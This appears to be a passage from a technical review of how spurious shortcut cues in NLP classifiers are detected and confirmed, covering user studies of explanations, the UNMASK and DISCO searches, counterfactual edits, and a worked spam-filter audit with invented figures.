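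These confused students came close to recognising a shortcut. They noticed that the model's reasons did not look like reasons, which is how a faithful explanation of a shortcut should seem to people. But they blamed their own understanding and asked for fuller explanations of why the words mattered. The study encouraged this because it aimed to teach people patterns that a model had learned and they had not. Lai, Liu and Tan distinguish between tasks in which a model imitates human judgement and tasks in which it discovers patterns that people have missed. In the second kind, a strange cue could be a discovery or a shortcut, and learners who assume that the model is more reliable than they are will take it for a discovery.

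The larger experiments in the same study measured accuracy. In one, 480 crowd workers judged 20 reviews each. Most first took a tutorial consisting of written guidelines, example reviews with highlights, or both. Accuracy was about 60 per cent with every tutorial, and only people who had read the guidelines or seen randomly chosen examples did significantly better than those with no tutorial. Choosing the examples carefully made no detectable difference. Yet 73.8 per cent of those who took a tutorial called it useful, so their opinion of it was a poor guide to what they had learned.

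A second group of 480 people all took the same tutorial and then received different kinds of help while judging. Highlighting the ten most important words in a single colour did not significantly improve accuracy over no help. Colouring the same words by the label they supported, red for "fake" and green for "genuine", raised accuracy above 70 per cent. Adding the model's prediction brought no further significant gain.

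One explanation is that the colours reveal the prediction. A classifier that adds up word weights usually predicts that a text with more dark red than dark green is fake. Some participants in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment described judging by colour in this way, and one who simply checked whether there was more red than green scored eight out of ten. A person can do this without reading the review or considering any cue.

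Lai, Liu and Tan hoped that people would spot spurious patterns and correct for them. In their example, "Chicago" would be only a point of comparison in a review of a New York hotel. But they drew their test reviews at random from the same Chicago collection as the training data, and they acknowledge that people are more likely to correct a model's errors when the new texts differ from that data.

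### Better accuracy through obedience

An earlier experiment lets us roughly estimate how much of the improvement comes from following the model. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), groups of 80 crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with different kinds of help from a linear classifier that was right 87 per cent of the time. The example-based explanation showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake review from the training data. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights.

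| Help | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without the predicted label, heatmaps improved accuracy slightly, and similar reviews did not improve it significantly. With the label, both explanations seem to help a good deal. But they also made people follow the model more often. People who saw the label and the heatmap agreed with the model on 78.7 per cent of the reviews. If someone agrees with the model at a rate f, regardless of whether it is right, then

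accuracy = 0.87 × f + 0.13 × (1 − f)

because the person is correct either by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one. At f = 0.787, this gives 71.2 per cent. The actual figure was 72.5 per cent, so all but about one percentage point of these people's accuracy can be accounted for without supposing that they could tell good predictions from bad ones.

Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that shaded words at random. People agreed with the model on 73.4 per cent of reviews when shown this heatmap, significantly more than when shown only the label. Even telling people that the model was only 50 per cent accurate made them trust it more than telling them nothing. Real heatmaps had a stronger effect than random ones, so the actual weights also influenced people. An explanation that reveals a shortcut should lower an auditor's confidence in the model, but almost any added detail raised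 people's trust in this study.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed this experiment to estimate how much each explanation improved people's accuracy over showing the predicted label alone. Real heatmaps improved accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), similar reviews by 8 points (4 to 11) and random heatmaps by 7 points (3 to 10). Similar reviews, the only example-based explanation in the experiment, thus helped about as much as random heatmaps. The reanalysis describes the heatmaps as coming from LIME, but Lai and Tan took them directly from the classifier's weights. This doesn't affect the estimates of human accuracy.

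Guo and colleagues also tested their method on sentiment, which people already judge well. Explanations changed accuracy by at most 2 points, and some changes lowered it. The hotel task probably showed large gains in good part because people do no better than chance at it without help.

Das and colleagues also measured task performance in the user study for their prototype network. Prototype examples helped non-experts recognise propaganda in news articles, but that is a different skill from noticing that the network relies on the style of one news outlet. If the test sentences share that style, an example chosen because of the style could even help people answer correctly.

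### Asking people about the model

Guo and colleagues give a formal reason to distinguish between the two skills. They treat an explanation as information for a specified decision and ask how much better a perfectly rational person could decide with it. When the decision is whether a review is fake, an explanation calculated from the review and the model's prediction adds nothing, because a perfectly rational reader already has all the information it contains about the review. Real people benefit only because they fail to extract that information themselves.

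The conclusion changes if the decision is about the model. A review doesn't contain the model's weights, so even an ideal reader could use an explanation to learn that the model relies on the word "Chicago". An experiment on shortcuts should therefore ask people about the model and score their answers against what the model does.

In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained two neural networks on online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. A judge then had to decide which kind of network had produced an explanation. The explanations listed one to five features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into more readable parts. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal judge would need. The judge they tested gained no accuracy from one or two features, 2 percentage points from three and 4 points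 from five, so it left most of the available information unused.

That judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, used in place of people, and the fault was a bias in the training data rather than a particular cue. The result therefore doesn't show how well people recognise shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues' user study came closer to showing this, but it used images rather than text.

In experiments with FIND (2020), a tool for debugging neural text classifiers, people saw word clouds showing what each feature inside the network responded to. They decided which features were irrelevant to the task, and the tool disabled them. The edited classifiers improved, including some whose training data was biased or differed from the test texts. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) reviews this and other work in which people use explanations to give feedback and correct a model.

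Of the studies described here that used text and human participants, FIND's come closest to measuring recognition, because people had to decide whether a cue was legitimate and their decisions affected the model. The researchers who read GrASP's newsgroup patterns and rejected 40 of them did something similar, but they were experts examining their own tool's output. FIND's classifiers improved, which is good evidence that people's judgements were useful on the whole. The improvement measures recognition less directly, since a classifier can improve even if people miss some shortcuts or discard some legitimate features.

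FIND's question also gave people a reason to be suspicious. Being asked whether a feature is relevant prompts people to consider that it might not be, whereas the hotel participants saw the model as a teacher. To measure how much this matters, experimenters could plant "honestly" in the training reviews of one classifier, train another without the planted link, and show participants explanations of both. Half the participants would use the explanations to judge reviews without any warning, and the other half would be told that the model might be relying on something irrelevant. Everyone would then say whether they would trust the model on reviews from a different source, and why. False alarms about the sound classifier would lower their scores, since otherwise a person who distrusts every model would get a perfect score. Repeating the test with a cue like "never", which has some bearing on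 the task, would show whether people can recognise a shortcut that looks relevant.

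## How can a suspected shortcut be confirmed?

A reader who sees "Chicago" or "honestly" in an explanation may suspect a shortcut, but the explanation may misrepresent the model, and the reader may misjudge the cue. Three checks can confirm the suspicion. The first is whether the cue correlates with a label in the data, because a model gains nothing in training from a cue that predicts no label. The second is whether the model makes the errors the shortcut would cause on texts where the cue predicts the wrong label. The third is the removal effect.

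For PLR, the effect of removing a feature can be calculated from the weights, but for a neural classifier someone has to rewrite texts, and most of the difficulties come from the rewriting. Ravuru and Srivastava combined all three checks in UNMASK, an automated search that doesn't need to start from an explanation.

### Proposing cues and filtering them

UNMASK starts with 5,000 training examples without their labels. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads them in batches of 40 and proposes up to five surface cues per batch. It writes each cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for whether the hypothesis contains one of 21 negation words. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the cue's description.

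On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 cues, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. Ravuru and Srivastava then applied Fisher's exact test to each pairing of a cue with a label. The test gives the probability of a link at least as strong as the observed one if the cue and label were unrelated. The 172 cues and three labels form 516 pairings, so about 26 links could pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that false discoveries should make up at most 5 per cent of the accepted links. They also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5.

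Testing so many cues will still turn up some that fit one sample by chance, so they repeated the test on the 30 per cent of examples they had set aside. Among the cues that passed, they grouped those that tended to occur together, kept the best from each group, and selected the ten with the highest combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

Because the cues are code, a reader can check exactly what each one means. One selected cue has the description "contradictory absolute terms", but its code returns true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the sentences don't contradict each other.

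### Texts where the cue points the wrong way

Next, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at training pairs whose label differs from the one their cue predicts. If a model relies on negation words, it should call too many of these pairs contradictions. They compared this rate with the rate for pairs without the cue, using a two-proportion z-test, which checks whether two rates differ by more than chance would usually produce.

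This check uses real texts and takes little effort, but pairs with and without a cue also differ in other ways. A neutral pair with a negated hypothesis may be closer to a contradiction than other neutral pairs, so even a good model might make more errors on it. All ten cues passed the check for both BERT and RoBERTa, so only the edits showed a difference in which cues the two models used.

### Editing the cue out

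GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. A program checked that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new pair without seeing the intended label. If an edit failed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again.

Ravuru and Srivastava measured how much each edit changed the model's probability for the label the cue predicts. They applied a paired t-test, which compares the average change with how much the changes vary from text to text. They counted a cue as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the test's p-value was below 0.01. The shifts in the table appear to be BERT's, since the paper reports shifts below 3 points in RoBERTa for the cues confirmed only in BERT.

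| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by the sentences | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| More than half the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
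| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in one sentence only | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Opposite absolutes in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
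| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The cue with the highest odds ratio was not confirmed for either model, largely because only 27 edited pairs were available. Its average shift is almost the same as that of the negation words, but by Ravuru and Srivastava's own estimate, the test had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Roughly 80 pairs would have raised the chance to 80 per cent at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this cue to show that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance, but it is a poor example because the test didn't establish that the models ignore it.

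### What else an edit changes

One reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and judged that 45 kept the correct label. The other five were borderline; one, for example, softened "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a model that judged every pair perfectly would show an average fall of about 10 points, more than most of the contradiction cues in the table produced.

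RoBERTa received the same edits, which provides a partial check on whether the edits changed the correct labels. Its predictions barely changed when "no" or "none" was removed from hypotheses whose premises contained words like "there" and "is", so those edits probably preserved the labels. This check isn't available for the cues confirmed for both models. A direct remedy would be to have people check every edited pair, and to compare the results with those from rewrites of similar size that keep the cue.

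Edits also tend to remove several cues at once. In the published example, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis is that neither kind may, "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis is that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". This edit removed four of the listed cues, so the shift can't be attributed to any one of them. The edit also added "cannot", a negation that isn't among the 21 words in the code. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "not", the measured shift understates its reliance on negation.

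Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that when cues are removed together, each shift is an upper bound on a cue's own contribution. The bound holds only if the edit removes the whole cue and the other cues affect the prediction in the same direction. They don't report how often GPT-4o failed to produce an acceptable edit, so it is unclear how many texts with hard-to-remove cues dropped out of the test.

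Word overlap is especially hard to isolate. Removing it means paraphrasing much of the hypothesis, which may lower BERT's confidence simply by making the hypothesis harder to match with the premise. Texts where overlap points to the wrong label are better evidence. On HANS pairs that are not entailments, BERT was right only 9.5 per cent of the time in the simplest category, where the hypothesis just rearranges words from the premise. Errors like these, combined with the results of editing, are much stronger evidence for the overlap shortcut than either is alone.

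### Sentiment, toxicity and the limits of the verdict

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same search on two collections of film reviews. It selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with odds ratios averaging about 5. The edits confirmed none of the 13 cues that had enough texts to test, and the average shift in each collection was below 1 point. BERT still detected the opinion when GPT-4o reworded it. This is the expected result for legitimate cues in a model that relies on more than a list of words, though it comes from a single training run.

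On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the edits confirmed all ten cues for both models. Removing religious, racial or sexual identity terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by between 43 and 52 points in one BERT run. These terms are shortcuts, since naming a religion doesn't make a comment toxic. But the largest shift, about 67 points, came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good evidence of toxicity. Here the edits show that BERT struggles to recognise toxic comments that don't contain an insult. That is a weakness, but a person still has to decide whether to call the cue a shortcut.

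In a stricter version of the test, GPT-4o removed one toxicity cue at a time and left the others in place. Interjections then no longer had a significant effect on BERT, so nine of the ten cues passed.

### Measuring the shift in logits

The size of a shift in probability also depends on how confident the model was to begin with. Suppose a cue adds 3 to the logit. Removing it lowers the probability from 73 to 12 per cent if the text's logit was 1, but only from 99.8 to 95.3 per cent if it was 6. Averaging over confident predictions can therefore make a strong dependence on a cue look weak, which may partly explain the tiny shifts on film reviews.

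Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, measure the strength of a shortcut as the average change in the logit when an edit switches the cue from one value to another. They also derive how large the change should be. If the model's probabilities match the training data exactly, and the cue is unrelated to the rest of the text once the label is known, then for a cue with two values

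change in logit = log(odds ratio of the cue and the label)

The strength of the association in the training data can be used to predict the effect of removing the cue. In one of their experiments, a model had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and one gender made up 95 per cent of one class and 5 per cent of the other. That gives an odds ratio of 361 and a predicted change of about 5.9, its natural logarithm. A much smaller measured change would suggest that the model relies on the cue less than the association in the training data would justify. A larger one would suggest that the edit removes more than the cue.

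Matton and colleagues then reversed the link between gender and occupation in the test data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random text of one class above a random text of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The average AUROC of six language models they had trained on the skewed data was 0.27. When they averaged each model's predictions for a male and a female version of each biography, it rose to 0.91. The models had evidently learned to distinguish the occupations, but gender had more influence on their original predictions.

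In a second task, language models without any extra training judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. The text ended with a user's opinion, which was usually wrong. AUROC was 0.11, and averaging over versions with different opinions raised it to 0.61. This evidence is unusually clean because a program can replace the opinion without changing the problem or the solution. However, the method can only confirm a suspected shortcut, because someone has to know the cue in advance.

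### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

If a model relies on a shortcut, training that weakens the cue's link with the label should improve its results where the shortcut fails. Ravuru and Srivastava grouped the training data by their cues and the label, then tried several repair methods. The table shows the best result for each model. For CivilComments, it gives accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, which are the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities.

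| Test | Model | Ordinary training | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| HANS | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

On HANS, where guessing gives 50 per cent, BERT gained 12.58 points. The best method there trains a small model on the cues alone, so that the main model can learn mainly what the cues don't explain, and gives extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label. On CivilComments, the best method retrains only the final layer on balanced groups. An earlier study reached 70.1 per cent with the same approach using groups labelled by hand, so the automatic cues did about as well without hand labelling.

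These gains support the selected cues as a set, but they give little evidence on whether the confirmation stage was necessary. Using the nine cues that passed the stricter test instead of all ten raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7 to 71.8 per cent, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. UNMASK's advantage over simpler searches depends on the repair method. With final-layer retraining, its cues gave 71.8 per cent, compared with 64.8 for a list of words strongly associated with the labels. With a method that trains a small model on the cues, the word list gave the higher accuracy, 69.3 per cent compared with 66.0.

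A smaller removal effect doesn't guarantee a better model. Retraining BERT's final layer on the inference data cut the removal effects by 62 per cent on average, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and didn't make the model more robust. To check a repair, an auditor should therefore repeat the edits and also test the model on texts where the cue misleads.

### Searches that start from the model

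UNMASK looks for associations in the data before it uses the model, whereas *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) starts from the model's predictions. It collects word sequences that occur often in the training texts, keeps those associated with a particular prediction, and inserts each one into other texts for which the model's prediction is uncertain. If the model's average probability for the expected label is above 0.7, the sequence becomes a rule. On one collection of film reviews, 350 frequent sequences gave 154 rules, including one that "because he's" leads BERT to predict a negative review.

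An auditor should test a suspected shortcut both by inserting the cue and by removing it. Insertion shows whether the cue can change the model's prediction when the text contains little other evidence, while removal shows whether the model needs the cue in texts that contain it. If a text contains two shortcuts, each may change the prediction when inserted elsewhere, yet removing only one may have no effect because the other is enough to sustain the prediction.

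DISCO's insertions can produce broken English, however. One test sentence begins "with rare birds in its with the shipping news before it", and a model's reaction to such text may not carry over to ordinary reviews. When Zhang and colleagues planted phrases in the training data, DISCO found all of them when they were common and strongly tied to a label, except in a collection of short film-review sentences. DISCO does not separate legitimate rules from spurious ones. Four machine-learning developers who judged the rules agreed completely on one dataset, but on another their agreement was no better than chance.

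Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to automate that separation. They scored words by BERT's attention, which measures how much the model draws on each word when combining information, and compared the scores across datasets. "Good" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" should matter only for films. The comparison also flags legitimate words that are specific to one subject, such as "delicious". To filter these out, they replaced each word with near-synonyms and kept the words whose replacement changed the model's accuracy. Crowd workers then judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment. The table shows the share that the workers considered shortcuts.

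| Reviews | By attention alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing datasets and replacing words with synonyms both help confirm a shortcut, but each can miss one. Ravuru and Srivastava object that the comparison needs a second dataset without the cue, which is hard to find when researchers collect their data in the same way. For example, if the second dataset contained fake reviews of Houston hotels, also written by crowd workers, the comparison would flag "Chicago" but might miss "my husband", because those reviews might use it too. Replacing words fails when the synonyms are also part of the shortcut, as in the reviews where Zhou and colleagues planted both "honestly" and "frankly speaking". Masking the identified words and retraining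 improved accuracy on other kinds of reviews by at most 1.4 points, so these words were not the main obstacle to using the model elsewhere.

### What explanations still add

An automated search can test only the cues it can propose. GPT-4o reads 40 examples at a time, so most batches would not contain a cue found in 1 per cent of texts. On CivilComments, UNMASK recovered six of the eight identities in the official labels but missed "male" and "female". DISCO is limited to frequent sequences, and Zhang and colleagues tested only unbroken ones, so DISCO as they tested it would miss a GrASP pattern with gaps.

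An explanation can point to a cue that nobody proposed, because it starts from a particular prediction. If a classifier makes a strange error, the patterns or training texts behind it are worth inspecting even if they are rare. Changes inside the model can also suggest shortcuts. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares each word's nearest neighbours in the model's representation before and after training on the task. A neutral word that has moved close to words of praise is a possible shortcut.

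UNMASK can't capture style or topic, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, because no simple line of code can pick out exactly the formal texts, for example. A reader may notice these features in whole training examples, but an edit can't isolate them well, since rewriting a casual review in formal English changes most of its words. A more informative test is to collect new texts in which style and label are no longer linked and count the classifier's errors.

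### An audit of a spam filter

The following audit, with invented messages, weights and counts, shows how the checks fit together. A PLR spam filter for text messages has a bias of −5.0, and one message reads "You have won £500, call 0900 to claim". The message matches four patterns, with weights in parentheses: "won" (2.2), the pound sign (1.8), "call" followed by a number (1.6), and the pound sign followed by a number (0.9). The weights and bias add up to a logit of 1.5, which gives a probability of 82 per cent for "spam".

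The flat list puts "won" first because it splits the pound sign's weight between two patterns. AXPLR adds these weights together in both of its arrangements, which puts the pound sign first with 2.7. The pound sign may be a shortcut, because an offer of money is a fair sign of spam but the currency shouldn't matter.

The auditor now retrieves training messages that mention money, choosing both spam and legitimate messages in each of two currencies, pounds and dollars. A plain list of the nearest messages would be almost all spam in pounds. In the chosen examples, the spam seems to come from Britain, while most of the legitimate messages mention American places. The auditor confirms from the records that the developers took the two classes from different countries.

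Among the training messages that mention money, 200 spam and 35 legitimate ones use pounds, while 10 spam and 105 legitimate ones use dollars. The odds ratio is (200 ÷ 35) ÷ (10 ÷ 105) = 60. Because all of these messages mention money, the ratio reflects the currency rather than the subject.

The auditor then runs the filter on held-back messages, swaps the currency in each message and runs the filter again. Two people read the edited messages and agree that every label is still correct.

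| Held-back messages | Number | Marked as spam | Marked as spam after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in pounds | 50 | 49 | 31 |
| Legitimate, in pounds | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Legitimate, in dollars | 25 | 0 | 6 |

The filter wrongly marked as spam 4 of the 10 legitimate messages in pounds and none of the 25 in dollars. By Fisher's exact test, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000. The swap shows that the currency is responsible. Removing the pound sign corrects all four false alarms but lets 18 spam messages through, and adding it causes the filter to mark six harmless messages as spam. PLR's arithmetic is exact, so there is no doubt about the effect on these messages. The rate of false alarms among British users remains very uncertain, however, because the sample has only ten legitimate messages in pounds.

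To repair the filter, the developers replace every currency sign with the same neutral marker, run GrASP again and retrain. In the new explanations, the weight of a number followed by "p", as in "50p per message", has risen from 0.3 to 1.4, so the model now relies on another sign of British origin. The auditor repeats the swap test, this time changing "p" to "cents", and predictions flip again. The auditor then has the developers replace coin units with the marker too.

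Finally, the auditor collects 200 ordinary messages from phone users in Britain, 40 of which mention pounds. The original filter marks nine of those 40 as spam, and the repaired filter marks one.
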